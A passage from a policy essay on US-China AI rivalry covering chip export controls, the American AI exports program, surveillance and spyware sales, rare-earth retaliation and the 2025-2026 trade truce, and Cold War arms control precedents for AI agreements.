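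Rivalry did shape the conditions that remain. Limits on remote access and checks on customers mainly serve to keep chips and computing power away from Chinese companies. The US government has described that risk in detail but has said nothing about repression by the buyer. Outsiders can't easily judge how strict even the security conditions are. The Middle East Institute (2026), which supports expanding sales to the Gulf, raised the idea of publishing them.

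The United States could ask for more than this in return for chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, wrote that Biden's worldwide chip rule was partly meant to create leverage in negotiations with individual countries. A country that wanted more chips than its cap allowed would have had to offer something in return, which could have included limits on surveillance. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS can still threaten to downgrade countries that tolerate evasion, but that threat also concerns diversion.

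### The programme for exporting complete AI systems

The American AI Exports Program, now officially the American SI Exports Program, puts the diffusion strategy into practice by promoting complete packages of chips, data tools, models, security and applications. The foreign availability argument is part of the application process. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires applicants to identify foreign competition in their target markets. A proposal generally has a stronger case if American support could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a "country of concern".

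This gives companies a reason to find Chinese competition wherever they want to sell, and in some markets it is easy to find. CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) reports that Huawei and Alibaba market "AI in a box", which bundles chips, cloud services and trained models for less technically advanced customers. China is therefore much better able to supply a basic working system than the best chips.

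Companies had submitted 78 applications by July 2026 (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). In November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). American diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign buyers, and the companies get faster export reviews and help finding federal financing. Since November 30, companies have also been able to apply for help with single deals without offering every layer.

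The rules exclude Chinese-owned members and Chinese models, and they require applicants to describe their privacy and security measures. They don't list the buyer's human rights record as a factor for officials to consider. A practical reason is that a group can be selected without naming a buyer. Officials can still examine the buyer when a company applies for an export licence, which selection does not guarantee. The programme therefore leaves room for restraint, but it puts a department that reviews risky sales under pressure to review them faster, and a competing Chinese bid now officially counts in a seller's favour.

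*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns that the government may use the programme to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If so, the programme would do little to help the US compete with China, but it would also have caused few risky sales.

Supporters also expect American products to spread American values. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* says that American standards for using AI will spread with the technology. That might happen if sellers wrote the standards into contracts and enforced them. But the Trump administration punished Anthropic for insisting on such limits at home, so foreign security ministries seem to have little reason to expect American suppliers to impose them.

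### Facial recognition

The foreign availability argument has its strongest factual support in surveillance technology. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, covers 1,636 AI export deals reaching 136 countries. Chinese companies accounted for 201 deals in facial recognition and American companies for 128.

The four economists also found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import surveillance AI from China. These governments showed no such preference for American AI or for other advanced Chinese technologies, so poorer countries' demand for cheaper Chinese goods doesn't fully explain the pattern. They were especially likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of domestic unrest, and the purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of their institutions.

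The study can't show that the cameras caused the decline, because a government that is becoming more repressive may both buy cameras and weaken its courts. It also counts deals rather than their size, and it omits secret deals. Still, it shows that China can supply this technology and that repressive governments want it. The timing of the purchases also makes its use hard to influence, because a government that buys facial recognition in response to protests has already decided what to use it for. An American seller who tried to forbid that use would probably lose the sale.

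American and European companies also sold surveillance technology abroad. Steven Feldstein found in a 2019 study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, that at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. Many governments bought from both, so an American sale often added to a Chinese one instead of replacing it. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that companies in France, Sweden and the Netherlands had sold surveillance tools to China itself, including facial recognition for the Shanghai police. A 2025 Associated Press investigation traced the role of IBM and other American companies in building China's police systems over decades. Much of this business predates the race framing, and the usual motive was profit.

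### Refusals that rivalry made easier

Rivalry can also make a government more willing to turn down such business. In October 2019, during Trump's first trade war with China, the Commerce Department listed Hikvision over Xinjiang, along with 27 other Chinese organisations, including the facial recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii and 20 police bodies. China could make its own cameras, so the foreign availability argument applied at least as well as it did to Saudi drones, although American chips were harder to replace. Washington still restricted the sales, and officials seem to find the argument less persuasive when the buyer is the rival.

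The abuses in Xinjiang were real and well documented, so rivalry wasn't the only reason for the listings. But rivalry made it easier for the government to act on the abuses, because it had less goodwill in Beijing to lose. Trump told Axios in June 2020 that he had held off on sanctioning Chinese officials over Xinjiang because "we were in the middle of a trade deal". He approved sanctions the next month, when relations had collapsed over the pandemic and Hong Kong.

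The Biden administration tried to apply the principle more widely. In December 2021 it launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative with Australia, Denmark and Norway. By March 2023 about two dozen other governments had endorsed a code of conduct that commits them to consider human rights when they license surveillance tools. The same month BIS confirmed in its rules that human rights abuses are grounds for inclusion on the Entity List, and it added companies or agencies from Myanmar, China, Nicaragua and Russia.

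Biden presented the initiative at a summit for democracies as a contrast to what he called digital authoritarianism, so rivalry probably helped recruit members. Their decision to join also counts against the claim that refusing a sale sets no useful example. But the code is voluntary, and endorsing it requires little of them. A member turning down a valuable customer because of the code would be better evidence.

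### Commercial spyware

Spyware, which governments buy to break into phones and read messages, is a useful comparison because its best-known sellers are Israeli and European, not Chinese. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus, on the Entity List. In March 2023 Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that endangers national security or that foreign governments have used for repression. The government's strongest motive for restraint was the threat to its own people. Officials said that at least 50 American government employees abroad were suspected or confirmed targets.

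The limits had some effect even though other companies sold similar tools. Soon after the listing, the rating agency Moody's warned that NSO might default on its debts. Losing access to American customers, investors and suppliers hurt the company because the industry relies on them so heavily.

In its first year, the second Trump administration loosened these limits but did not repeal Biden's order. In August 2025 ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, lifted a stop-work order on a $2 million contract with Paragon, a spyware company founded in Israel and later bought by an American private equity firm. American investors took control of NSO that autumn. On December 30 the Treasury removed sanctions from three people it had linked to Intellexa, the group behind the Predator spyware. The department said they had asked for reconsideration and had taken steps to separate themselves from the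 group.

Officials did not cite China as a reason for any of this. ICE's work on immigration and crime is a likelier motive for reviving the Paragon contract, and American ownership may have made the purchase easier to defend. The comparison with drones isn't exact, because the ICE contract is a government purchase and the drone policy governs exports. But the same administration relaxed both sets of limits within a few months and made the China argument only for drones. Some of the loosening on drones might therefore have happened without that argument.

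## What economic interdependence prevents and what the chip controls have cost

The United States and China traded more than half a trillion dollars' worth of goods in 2024, and each bought things from the other that it could not easily make or find elsewhere. Political scientists call this mutual reliance interdependence, and it is the main economic objection to rivalry framing. If breaking trade and supply chain ties would hurt both countries, each has a selfish reason to limit its export restrictions, whether or not it trusts the other.

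### How trade could restrain rivals

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye gave the argument its modern form in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). They argued that when countries depend on each other in many ways, military threats become less useful and governments have more to lose from a quarrel. But dependence is rarely equal, and the less dependent side can use the difference to get its way. *The End of the Long American Century*, their 2025 essay reprinted by Kritik Bakis, applies this reasoning to Trump's tariffs. China exported about three times as much to the United States as it imported from there, so it had fewer American goods to tax in return, and they thought this made it weaker on trade alone. But it could also retaliate in other ways, they added, such as punishing Apple or Boeing or cutting off rare minerals. They also expected the cost of undoing so much trade to give both governments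 some reason to compromise.

The two-country stag hunt can include this cost. Without trade, restraint was the better choice only if a government put the probability of its rival's restraint, *p*, at 2/3 or more. Now suppose that trade breaks down whenever either side races, costing each of them *c*. Restraint is then worth 4*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) and racing is worth *p* + 2 − *c*, so restraint is better when *p* is at least 2/(3 + *c*). If *c* is 1, the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2. In this model, trade reduces the trust a government needs to choose restraint, but it doesn't make the rival more trustworthy.

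Dale Copeland amended the argument in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), proposing that leaders care less about today's trade than about the trade they expect. A country that relies on a foreign supplier has a reason for peace if it expects to keep that supplier, but a reason to go to war while it still can if it expects to be cut off. In the game, *c* drops to zero when both sides believe that trade will end whatever they do, and the threshold returns to 2/3. In the best-known example, Japan bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply in the summer of 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

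Copeland reviewed 40 sets of great-power crises and wars between 1790 and 1991 and reported that about 87% of cases supported his theory. Benjamin Fordham, one of the reviewers in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), was not persuaded by that figure because Copeland had studied only crises, wars and the periods leading up to them. This left out countries that stayed at peace, such as Britain and the United States after 1896, where growing trade may have helped keep the peace. Fordham also pointed out that assassinations and other pressures had filled Japan's leadership with uncompromising men, and that other leaders with the same oil problem might have chosen differently. He still accepted the central idea that expected trade matters, and thought it was a better way to measure the cost that Keohane and Nye's tradition had always emphasised.

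*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) was more pessimistic. It argued that trade, money and information tend to pass through a few hubs with far more connections than anywhere else. A government with legal authority over a hub and suitable institutions at home can watch what passes through the hub (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). The United States and its allies could do both with the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. On the internet, the United States could gather information but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off. Farrell and Newman expected such imbalances to last, whereas Keohane and Nye had expected them to fade as more connections formed across the networks.

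Chips fit Farrell and Newman's account well, because the Foreign Direct Product Rule lets Washington exploit chip factories' reliance on American tools. China has dominated rare earth refining for decades, but its first comprehensive export control law took effect only in December 2020.

Critics of the chip controls draw on all of these ideas. They predict that the controls will hurt American companies, speed up China's search for substitutes and provoke retaliation that eventually forces Washington back to restraint.

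### What American suppliers lost

In *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and three other economists measured the damage to American companies. They collected the dates when BIS put Chinese organisations on the Entity List or two related lists, and used a database of business relationships to identify those organisations' American suppliers. They then compared the suppliers with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no customer on a list.

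In 250 cases between 2010 and 2022, a supplier's shares fell within days by about 2.5% more than movements in the wider market would explain. The loss averaged $857 million per supplier, or about $130 billion for all 156. Over the next three years, affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6% compared with similar companies. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its usual level. Banks gave these suppliers smaller term loans and charged higher interest margins.

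Crosignani and colleagues found that the suppliers did not make up the lost business by gaining customers in the United States or in friendly countries such as Japan and South Korea. The suppliers also pulled back from unlisted Chinese companies, ending 50% to 75% more of these relationships than they otherwise would have and starting 60% to 68% fewer new ones with Chinese customers. They may have feared that an unlisted customer would pass their goods to a listed one or be listed next. BIS therefore can't guarantee narrow controls by keeping the list short, because cautious exporters will also avoid some companies that aren't on it.

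The $130 billion figure is the average loss multiplied by the number of suppliers. It measures the fall in the companies' market value rather than money they had lost. For the results on revenue and jobs, the four economists left out 17 suppliers whose shares had fallen more after a later listing of the same customer than after the first. They say including these companies gives similar but noisier results. Because they studied controls on particular customers, the figures don't cover the chip rules that have applied to all of China since October 2022.

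*Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, uses an economic model to argue that American chipmakers shut out of China would earn less, spend less on research and gradually lose their lead. This is close to Jensen Huang's argument that sales to China help pay for the next chip. Crosignani and colleagues' results support only the claim that revenue falls. The companies did not significantly cut capital spending, though that covers buildings and equipment rather than research.

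Nvidia's experience doesn't fit the argument well. It took a multibillion-dollar charge on unsold H20 chips in 2025, but its annual revenue had grown from about $27 billion to more than $130 billion in the first two years after the October 2022 controls, because customers elsewhere wanted more AI chips than it could make. A company growing that fast can lose a large market and still fund its research, but most suppliers in the New York Fed study had no such boom.

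The controls clearly hurt suppliers, but that doesn't show that they hurt the United States as a whole. Crosignani and colleagues mention a model by Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman in which broad limits on chip exports could leave Americans better off. Crosignani and colleagues did not try to estimate the security benefits. A government might reasonably accept large losses to keep a rival's military weaker, but only if it believed the rival couldn't get the goods elsewhere.

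### The satellite precedent

Satellite makers had faced that problem earlier. In February 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed near a village moments after take-off. Two American companies, Loral and Hughes, helped Chinese engineers understand this and earlier launch failures, and members of Congress worried that the advice would also improve Chinese missiles. Congress responded by moving commercial communications satellites from the Commerce Department's control list to the State Department's munitions list, effective March 1999.

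Exporting a satellite now required the same kind of licence as exporting a weapon, even if the buyer was French or Canadian. Foreign satellites with American parts fell under the same rules. European manufacturers saw an opportunity, and Thales Alenia Space began to sell satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning they had no parts covered by the American arms regulations. China launched one in 2007.

How much business American companies lost is still in dispute. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents the manufacturers, said that America's share of world satellite exports had fallen from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005, and that the controls had cost $21 billion in revenue over a decade. But 1995 is an odd starting point, because it was four years before the change and the State Department still licensed the most advanced commercial satellites at the time. After 2000 the telecoms bust shrank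 the market, and European companies had become better competitors anyway. Customers ordered only a couple of dozen large satellites a year worldwide, so a few contracts could also move a country's share by several percentage points.

In a government survey of the industry, companies reported losing roughly $600 million a year in foreign sales to export controls from 2003 to 2006, less than a third of the association's annual average. Even this figure may be too high, because companies have an incentive to blame regulators for lost sales, but it also leaves out potential customers who never contacted them.

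Congress eventually accepted that the controls were too broad. In January 2013 it allowed the president to return most commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's list, but it kept the ban on sending them to China. The transfer took effect in November 2014. The ITAR-free satellites were less independent of American parts than advertised. In 2013 the American supplier Aeroflex settled charges that it had exported controlled parts without the right licences, including some for these satellites, and Thales Alenia Space gave up the product line.

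The satellite controls failed mainly because an ally's companies could supply most of what America withheld. AI chips are different for now. Edward Fishman argues in Foreign Affairs that a country needs a near monopoly to control a chokepoint, and that Nvidia's share of more than 85% of the AI chip market amounts to one. Chipmaking machines were more like satellites at first. For years, Chinese companies under American controls bought more from the Dutch manufacturer ASML, until the Netherlands restricted its sales too. Even a narrow control can therefore do a lot of harm for little benefit if allies don't join it.

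### Whether the controls created China's substitutes

In a 2024 article in American Affairs, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argued that the controls have backfired. Beijing had subsidised Chinese makers of chip equipment for years, but Chinese chip factories preferred better foreign machines, so the domestic equipment makers had few demanding customers to learn from. The controls forced the factories and equipment makers to work together, with Huawei organising much of the effort.

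The New York Fed study supports part of this. After BIS listed a Chinese company, the company lost American suppliers but gained enough Chinese ones that its total barely changed. Suppliers in other countries that sold to listed Chinese companies also earned more revenue. But the number of suppliers doesn't measure whether the replacement parts were as good, and quality matters most for the most advanced chips.

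Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) suggest in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that chip restrictions also encouraged China to rely on open models, which developers can adapt to whatever hardware is available. They counted how often people copied language-model projects to work on them on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, around four American policy announcements between August 2022 and December 2024. After the announcements, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 in the group they associated with China, or about one extra copy a week for every seven projects, and by 0.012 in the American group.

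They counted any copy made before 18:00 as Chinese and any later one as American. GitHub's public logs use Universal Time, so the "Chinese" hours include Europe's entire working day and the morning on America's east coast. Some of the supposed Chinese response may therefore have come from Europe or America. The choice of announcements is a problem too. One of the four was the CHIPS and Science Act, which mainly subsidised American factories. DeepSeek also released its V3 model less than four weeks after the controls of December 2024, and programmers might have rushed to copy code because of that release, regardless of the controls.

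Jin and colleagues also found that after 2022 Chinese researchers published more papers, relative to American researchers, on running AI with less computing power. They compared numbers of papers rather than shares of each country's research, so some of the increase may reflect the general growth of Chinese AI research. But chip scarcity is still a plausible cause. DeepSeek trained its best-known early models on the H800, a chip Nvidia had slowed down for China, and DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to get around its limits.

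The strongest objection to the backfire argument is that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before the chip controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and announced its Made in China 2025 plan for advanced industries a year later. Jin and colleagues themselves trace Chinese support for open and collaborative innovation to 2015. Beijing's behaviour in 2026 is even better evidence. When Washington approved H200 sales, China let in only a small number, which it would not have done if it wanted substitutes only because it couldn't buy the originals.

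A weaker version of Triolo's argument still holds despite this objection. Subsidies existed before 2022, but few customers were willing to buy Chinese equipment, and the controls helped to change that. Copeland's theory also suggests why offering chips again did little to reverse the shift. Once Washington had shown that it would cut off supplies, Chinese officials had reason to expect it to do so again. Its decision to ban the H20 in 2025 and then allow it again within three months can't have reassured them.

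### How large the gap still is

Domestic production has grown, but China still has far less computing power. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading AI chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Analysts estimate that the chip scores about 12,500 on the American performance scale, compared with 15,800 for an H200. The planned 910Cs would therefore provide about half as much raw computing power as the nearly 900,000 H200s that Washington approved in six months. Actual output may have differed from the plan, and the comparison leaves out Huawei's other chips and those of smaller Chinese makers such as Cambricon.

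Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, reports that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, could process the equivalent of 1.12 million eight-inch wafers a month at the end of September 2026, about 10% more than a year earlier. Most of that capacity is for ordinary chips in cars, appliances and phones, so it is a poor measure of AI chip production. Tao, who writes for the state-owned Global Times, quotes a Chinese industry expert who says the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers, remain a bottleneck. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a state-backed team in Shenzhen had built a prototype of such a machine, but that it had not yet made working chips.

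Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15%. This fivefold gap is smaller than the tenfold gap in some other estimates. Epoch could find only a fraction of the world's clusters, and Chinese companies have good reasons not to publicize theirs.

Smuggling makes the Chinese total harder to estimate. The think tank CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Smuggled chips could therefore have been anything from a negligible to a large part of China's supply. Renting chips abroad adds an unknown amount, at least until the November 2026 rule takes full effect.

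The best Chinese models are only some months behind, a much narrower gap than the one in computing power. Critics of the controls can say that China kept up without the chips, and supporters can say that it would have been level or ahead with them. Nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built with unlimited access to Nvidia's products. Still, Tao's article, which ran in a state newspaper with little reason to exaggerate China's weakness, quotes the Chinese expert Xiang Ligang as saying that the gap between the best models "could persist for quite some time". He blamed the cost of building large training clusters.

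Xiang also expected China to match or beat the United States at making useful AI cheap and widely available. Running existing models is less demanding than training new ones, and another expert Tao quotes said chips from Huawei and Cambricon could already handle many such tasks. A third said a long halt in Nvidia's shipments could speed up the shift to domestic chips. The controls seem to have slowed China at the frontier more than they have limited its everyday use of AI. That is better news for an official who fears a decisive military breakthrough than for one who measures success by whose technology the world uses.

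### The rare-earth retaliation of 2025

Rare earths go into the strong magnets used in cars, missiles, wind turbines and the machines that make chips. China refines about 90% of the world's supply, so by Fishman's test China has a chokepoint as good as Nvidia's.

In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Beijing began to require export licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them. Deliveries slowed within weeks, and Ford shut a car plant in Chicago for a week in May because it had run out of magnets. Washington then restricted sales to China of chip-design software and aircraft engine parts, among other things. The two governments eased these measures after talks in London in June, and in July Washington agreed to allow sales of the H20 chip to China again.

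A larger exchange began on September 29, when BIS issued its rule on subsidiaries. Until then, a Chinese company on the Entity List could keep buying American goods through a subsidiary that BIS had not listed. Under the new rule, any company at least half owned by listed companies faced the same restrictions as its owners. BIS had a sound reason, since companies can create subsidiaries faster than officials can list them. But the rule also restricted thousands of companies at once, without anyone having examined what most of them did, which is hard to reconcile with restraint in imposing controls.

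On October 9 China widened its own export controls, adding five more rare earths and certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. From December 1, a foreign manufacturer would also have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. This requirement, China's answer to the Foreign Direct Product Rule, could have given Beijing a say over trade between two other countries in products containing a few cents' worth of rare earths. The next day Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods and new controls on critical software.

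Neither threat took effect. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on October 30. In November, Washington suspended the subsidiary rule for a year and cut some tariffs, while Beijing suspended its October controls for a year but kept the licensing requirements it had introduced in April.

The American subsidiary rule may have affected when China imposed its controls more than whether it imposed them. Officials could hardly have drafted such complicated regulations in ten days, so Beijing had probably prepared them earlier and used the rule as an occasion to issue them. Beijing also had the tariffs to respond to and wanted something to bargain with at the upcoming summit.

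The episode did restore some American restraint. BIS gave up, at least temporarily, a control it had called necessary for national security only weeks earlier. It kept the chip controls themselves, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

### The truce after November 2026

The suspensions were due to end in November 2026, and both governments extended them by only two months. Washington moved first, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026), and China's commerce ministry followed on November 9 (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). Fitzgerald (2026), in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, describes the two announcements as the formal extension of the truce. Later that month, China also extended a separate pause covering gallium, germanium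 and other minerals that chipmakers use (Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026)).

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| American rule on subsidiaries of listed companies | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| China's October 2025 controls on rare earths, diamonds and battery technology | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
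| China's special curbs on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to the United States | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| China's April 2025 licences for seven rare earths | In force |
| American controls on advanced chips | In force, and wider since November 2026 |

The truce faced a test on November 16, a week after its extension, when BIS issued its rule on remote access to chips. In 2025, China had threatened the world's manufacturers within ten days of a new American rule. This time its commerce ministry said it firmly opposed the measure and did little else in public. Washington blacklisted Megaspeed on November 23, and news of the longer pause on gallium and germanium came the next day.

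So new controls don't always bring retaliation. Beijing may have held back because the rule falls mostly on data centres in other countries, or because it blamed the rule on a divided administration and didn't want to punish Trump for it. It may also have been waiting for the January deadline, which would be a better moment to object. According to Ng, Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

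### Mutual benefit or mutual threat

If the truce rested on mutual benefit, the two governments would probably trade more and give up their restrictions for good. Some of this has happened. Ng reports that earlier summits in 2026 produced a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of trade, and that a new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on November 13. An agricultural working group under the board was due to meet soon afterwards. George Chen, a consultant, said farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chips.

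On chips and minerals, the truce looks much more like mutual deterrence. Both governments suspended their autumn 2025 measures rather than repealing them, first for a year and then for two months, and each can restore its own by letting the suspension lapse. A government that had come to see the other's gain as harmless would not need such short deadlines.

The result is also evidence against using the trade balance as a measure of power. China was the weaker side by that measure, yet Washington withdrew a rule to get minerals flowing again. Keohane and Nye had warned that minerals could offset China's weakness, and expected both sides to learn where each was vulnerable as the trade war went on. The vulnerabilities they found resembled Farrell and Newman's chokepoints more than general shared interests, because they depended on whether a buyer could find another supplier in time. Half a trillion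 dollars of trade in toys, soybeans and phones gave both countries something to lose, but it had not stopped either from escalating in September and October.

The two explanations overlap, because a threat to cut off trade works only if the trade is valuable. But restraint based on shared gains should grow as trade grows, while restraint based on a threat lasts only as long as the threat does, and each government is working to free itself from the other's threat.

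Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Financial Times in autumn 2025 that China's leverage over critical minerals would last no more than 12 to 24 months. The Pentagon had already bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs America's main rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. The Australian company Lynas had begun refining some of the scarcer rare earths in Malaysia. Yet a year later, Washington still thought it worth keeping the subsidiary rule suspended.

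Japan's experience suggests that Bessent was optimistic. China held back rare earths from Japan in 2010 during a dispute over islands. Japan responded by paying for new mines abroad, building stockpiles and designing products that needed less of the metals. Over the following decade, China's share of Japan's supply fell from about 90% to about 60%, which was a real improvement but still left Japan dependent on China for most of its rare earths. The scarcest metals are the hardest to replace, and a factory can stop if it lacks just one of them.

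China may need just as long to replace the best American chips. If the United States finds other sources of minerals first, it will have less reason to hold back on controls, and rules like the one on subsidiaries could return. If China builds good enough chips first, the United States will lose its best means of pressure while China keeps its hold on rare earths. Copeland's theory suggests a danger before either happens, because a government that expects to lose its leverage has a reason to use it while it still works.

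Rivalry framing makes this more likely because it leads each side to treat any reliance on the other as a weakness to remove. In the game, every new mine or chip factory lowers *c*, so restraint breaks down at a lower level of distrust. Independence would have one advantage, since a country that can't be cut off has less to fear and less reason to prepare its own retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union traded very little during the Cold War and still agreed to limit their most dangerous weapons, but they had to rely on treaties and inspections.

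## Agreements between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union signed several arms control treaties while each aimed thousands of nuclear warheads at the other, so rivalry doesn't rule out joint restraint. Some of those treaties held and one failed badly, and the reasons help us judge the few understandings on AI that Washington and Beijing have reached since 2024.

### Why enemies sign treaties

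Rivals sometimes share a danger that neither can escape alone. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the original hotline. Both feared an accidental war, and the link didn't require either to give up any weapons.

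Rivals may also want to avoid paying for a race that neither expects to win. By the late 1960s both superpowers could build missile defences, but each knew that the other would respond with more missiles. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 they limited themselves to two defended sites each and relied on their own spy satellites to check compliance. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

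A third motive for rivals to agree is to keep other countries from catching up, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed identical drafts of a treaty to prevent that in August 1967, while American planes were bombing North Vietnam and the Soviet Union was supplying North Vietnam's air defences. The treaty opened for signature the following July.

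The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five of today's nine nuclear-armed countries as nuclear powers, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Its other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let international inspectors check their civilian nuclear material. In return, they get access to nuclear energy technology and a promise of disarmament negotiations.

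Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the superpowers colluded to preserve their advantage over everyone else. Events in 1977 fit this account well. Moscow told Washington that a Soviet satellite had spotted what looked like a South African nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. American officials confirmed the finding, and Western governments pressed South Africa into abandoning the test. South Africa later built six bombs in secret.

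The treaty did much less to restrain its sponsors. Their combined stockpile grew from under 40,000 warheads in 1968 to more than 60,000 in 1986. China, which had tested its own bomb in 1964, denounced the treaty as a superpower monopoly and didn't join until 1992. Many countries joined so that their neighbours wouldn't build a bomb either, so collusion between the sponsors can't fully explain the treaty. Still, it shows that a concern with relative gains can make rivals more likely to agree, if the agreement lets both gain on everyone else.

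The United States and China now lead in AI, and both would suffer if a terrorist group obtained a model that could shut down power grids. Under a similar bargain, each government would restrain sales by stopping its own companies from releasing such models. Neither has publicly offered this. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. Washington is promoting complete packages of American AI. A model is also far easier to copy than a uranium enrichment plant.

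### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also had American and Soviet backing, but it had no inspectors. It bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Outsiders can rarely tell what a laboratory is for, because the same equipment can produce vaccines or weapons.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. By 1974 it had set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that was disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical business. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas tell its history in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012).

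In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other members of the Biological Weapons Convention could complain to the UN Security Council, but Moscow had a veto there. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

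Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat, said he had believed the Americans were cheating too until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991. Inspections could have corrected that mistake years earlier, though they might not have stopped leaders who wanted the weapons regardless. The United States could tolerate an unverified ban because it had already renounced germ weapons in 1969 and had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A government that expected AI to determine who won the next war could not accept the same risk of cheating.

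In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections must reveal enough to prove a state's compliance, but not so much that its rival can use the information against it. In 2001, the Bush administration rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it feared they would put American biodefence and commercial secrets at risk.

An AI agreement would face the same problems. The two governments would need a shared definition of what they were limiting, and a dangerous model is much harder to define than a nuclear explosion. They would also need a way to check compliance. Satellites can find large data centres, and only a few factories make advanced chips, so governments might be able to verify a limit on computing power. Satellites can't show whether a weapon's software makes decisions without a human, and an army that let its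 rival inspect the software could reveal how to defeat the weapon. Finally, each side would have to gain more by complying than by cheating, or the agreement would last only until cheating became easy.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

On May 14, 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first government talks devoted to AI. Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks six months earlier at a summit in California. The two sides issued no joint statement. In its summary, the White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said it had raised concerns about "the misuse of AI," including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had objected sternly to American restrictions and "suppression" in AI.

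The United States wanted China to limit how it used AI, while China wanted the United States to narrow its export controls. Neither got what it asked for, and they held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi made more progress when they met in Lima on November 16, 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed that countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Beijing's summary made the same points, so there is less doubt about what both leaders accepted than there is for the other understandings.

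The principle covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could still let AI detect an apparent attack, assess its severity and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to approve. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect even this narrow principle, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions.

Neither leader gave up anything he was known to want. That probably made agreement easier, and it gives both countries little reason to cheat. The following month Congress wrote a similar principle into American law as a statement of policy, but this did not create a way for either country to check the other's compliance.

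### The incident channel of September 2026

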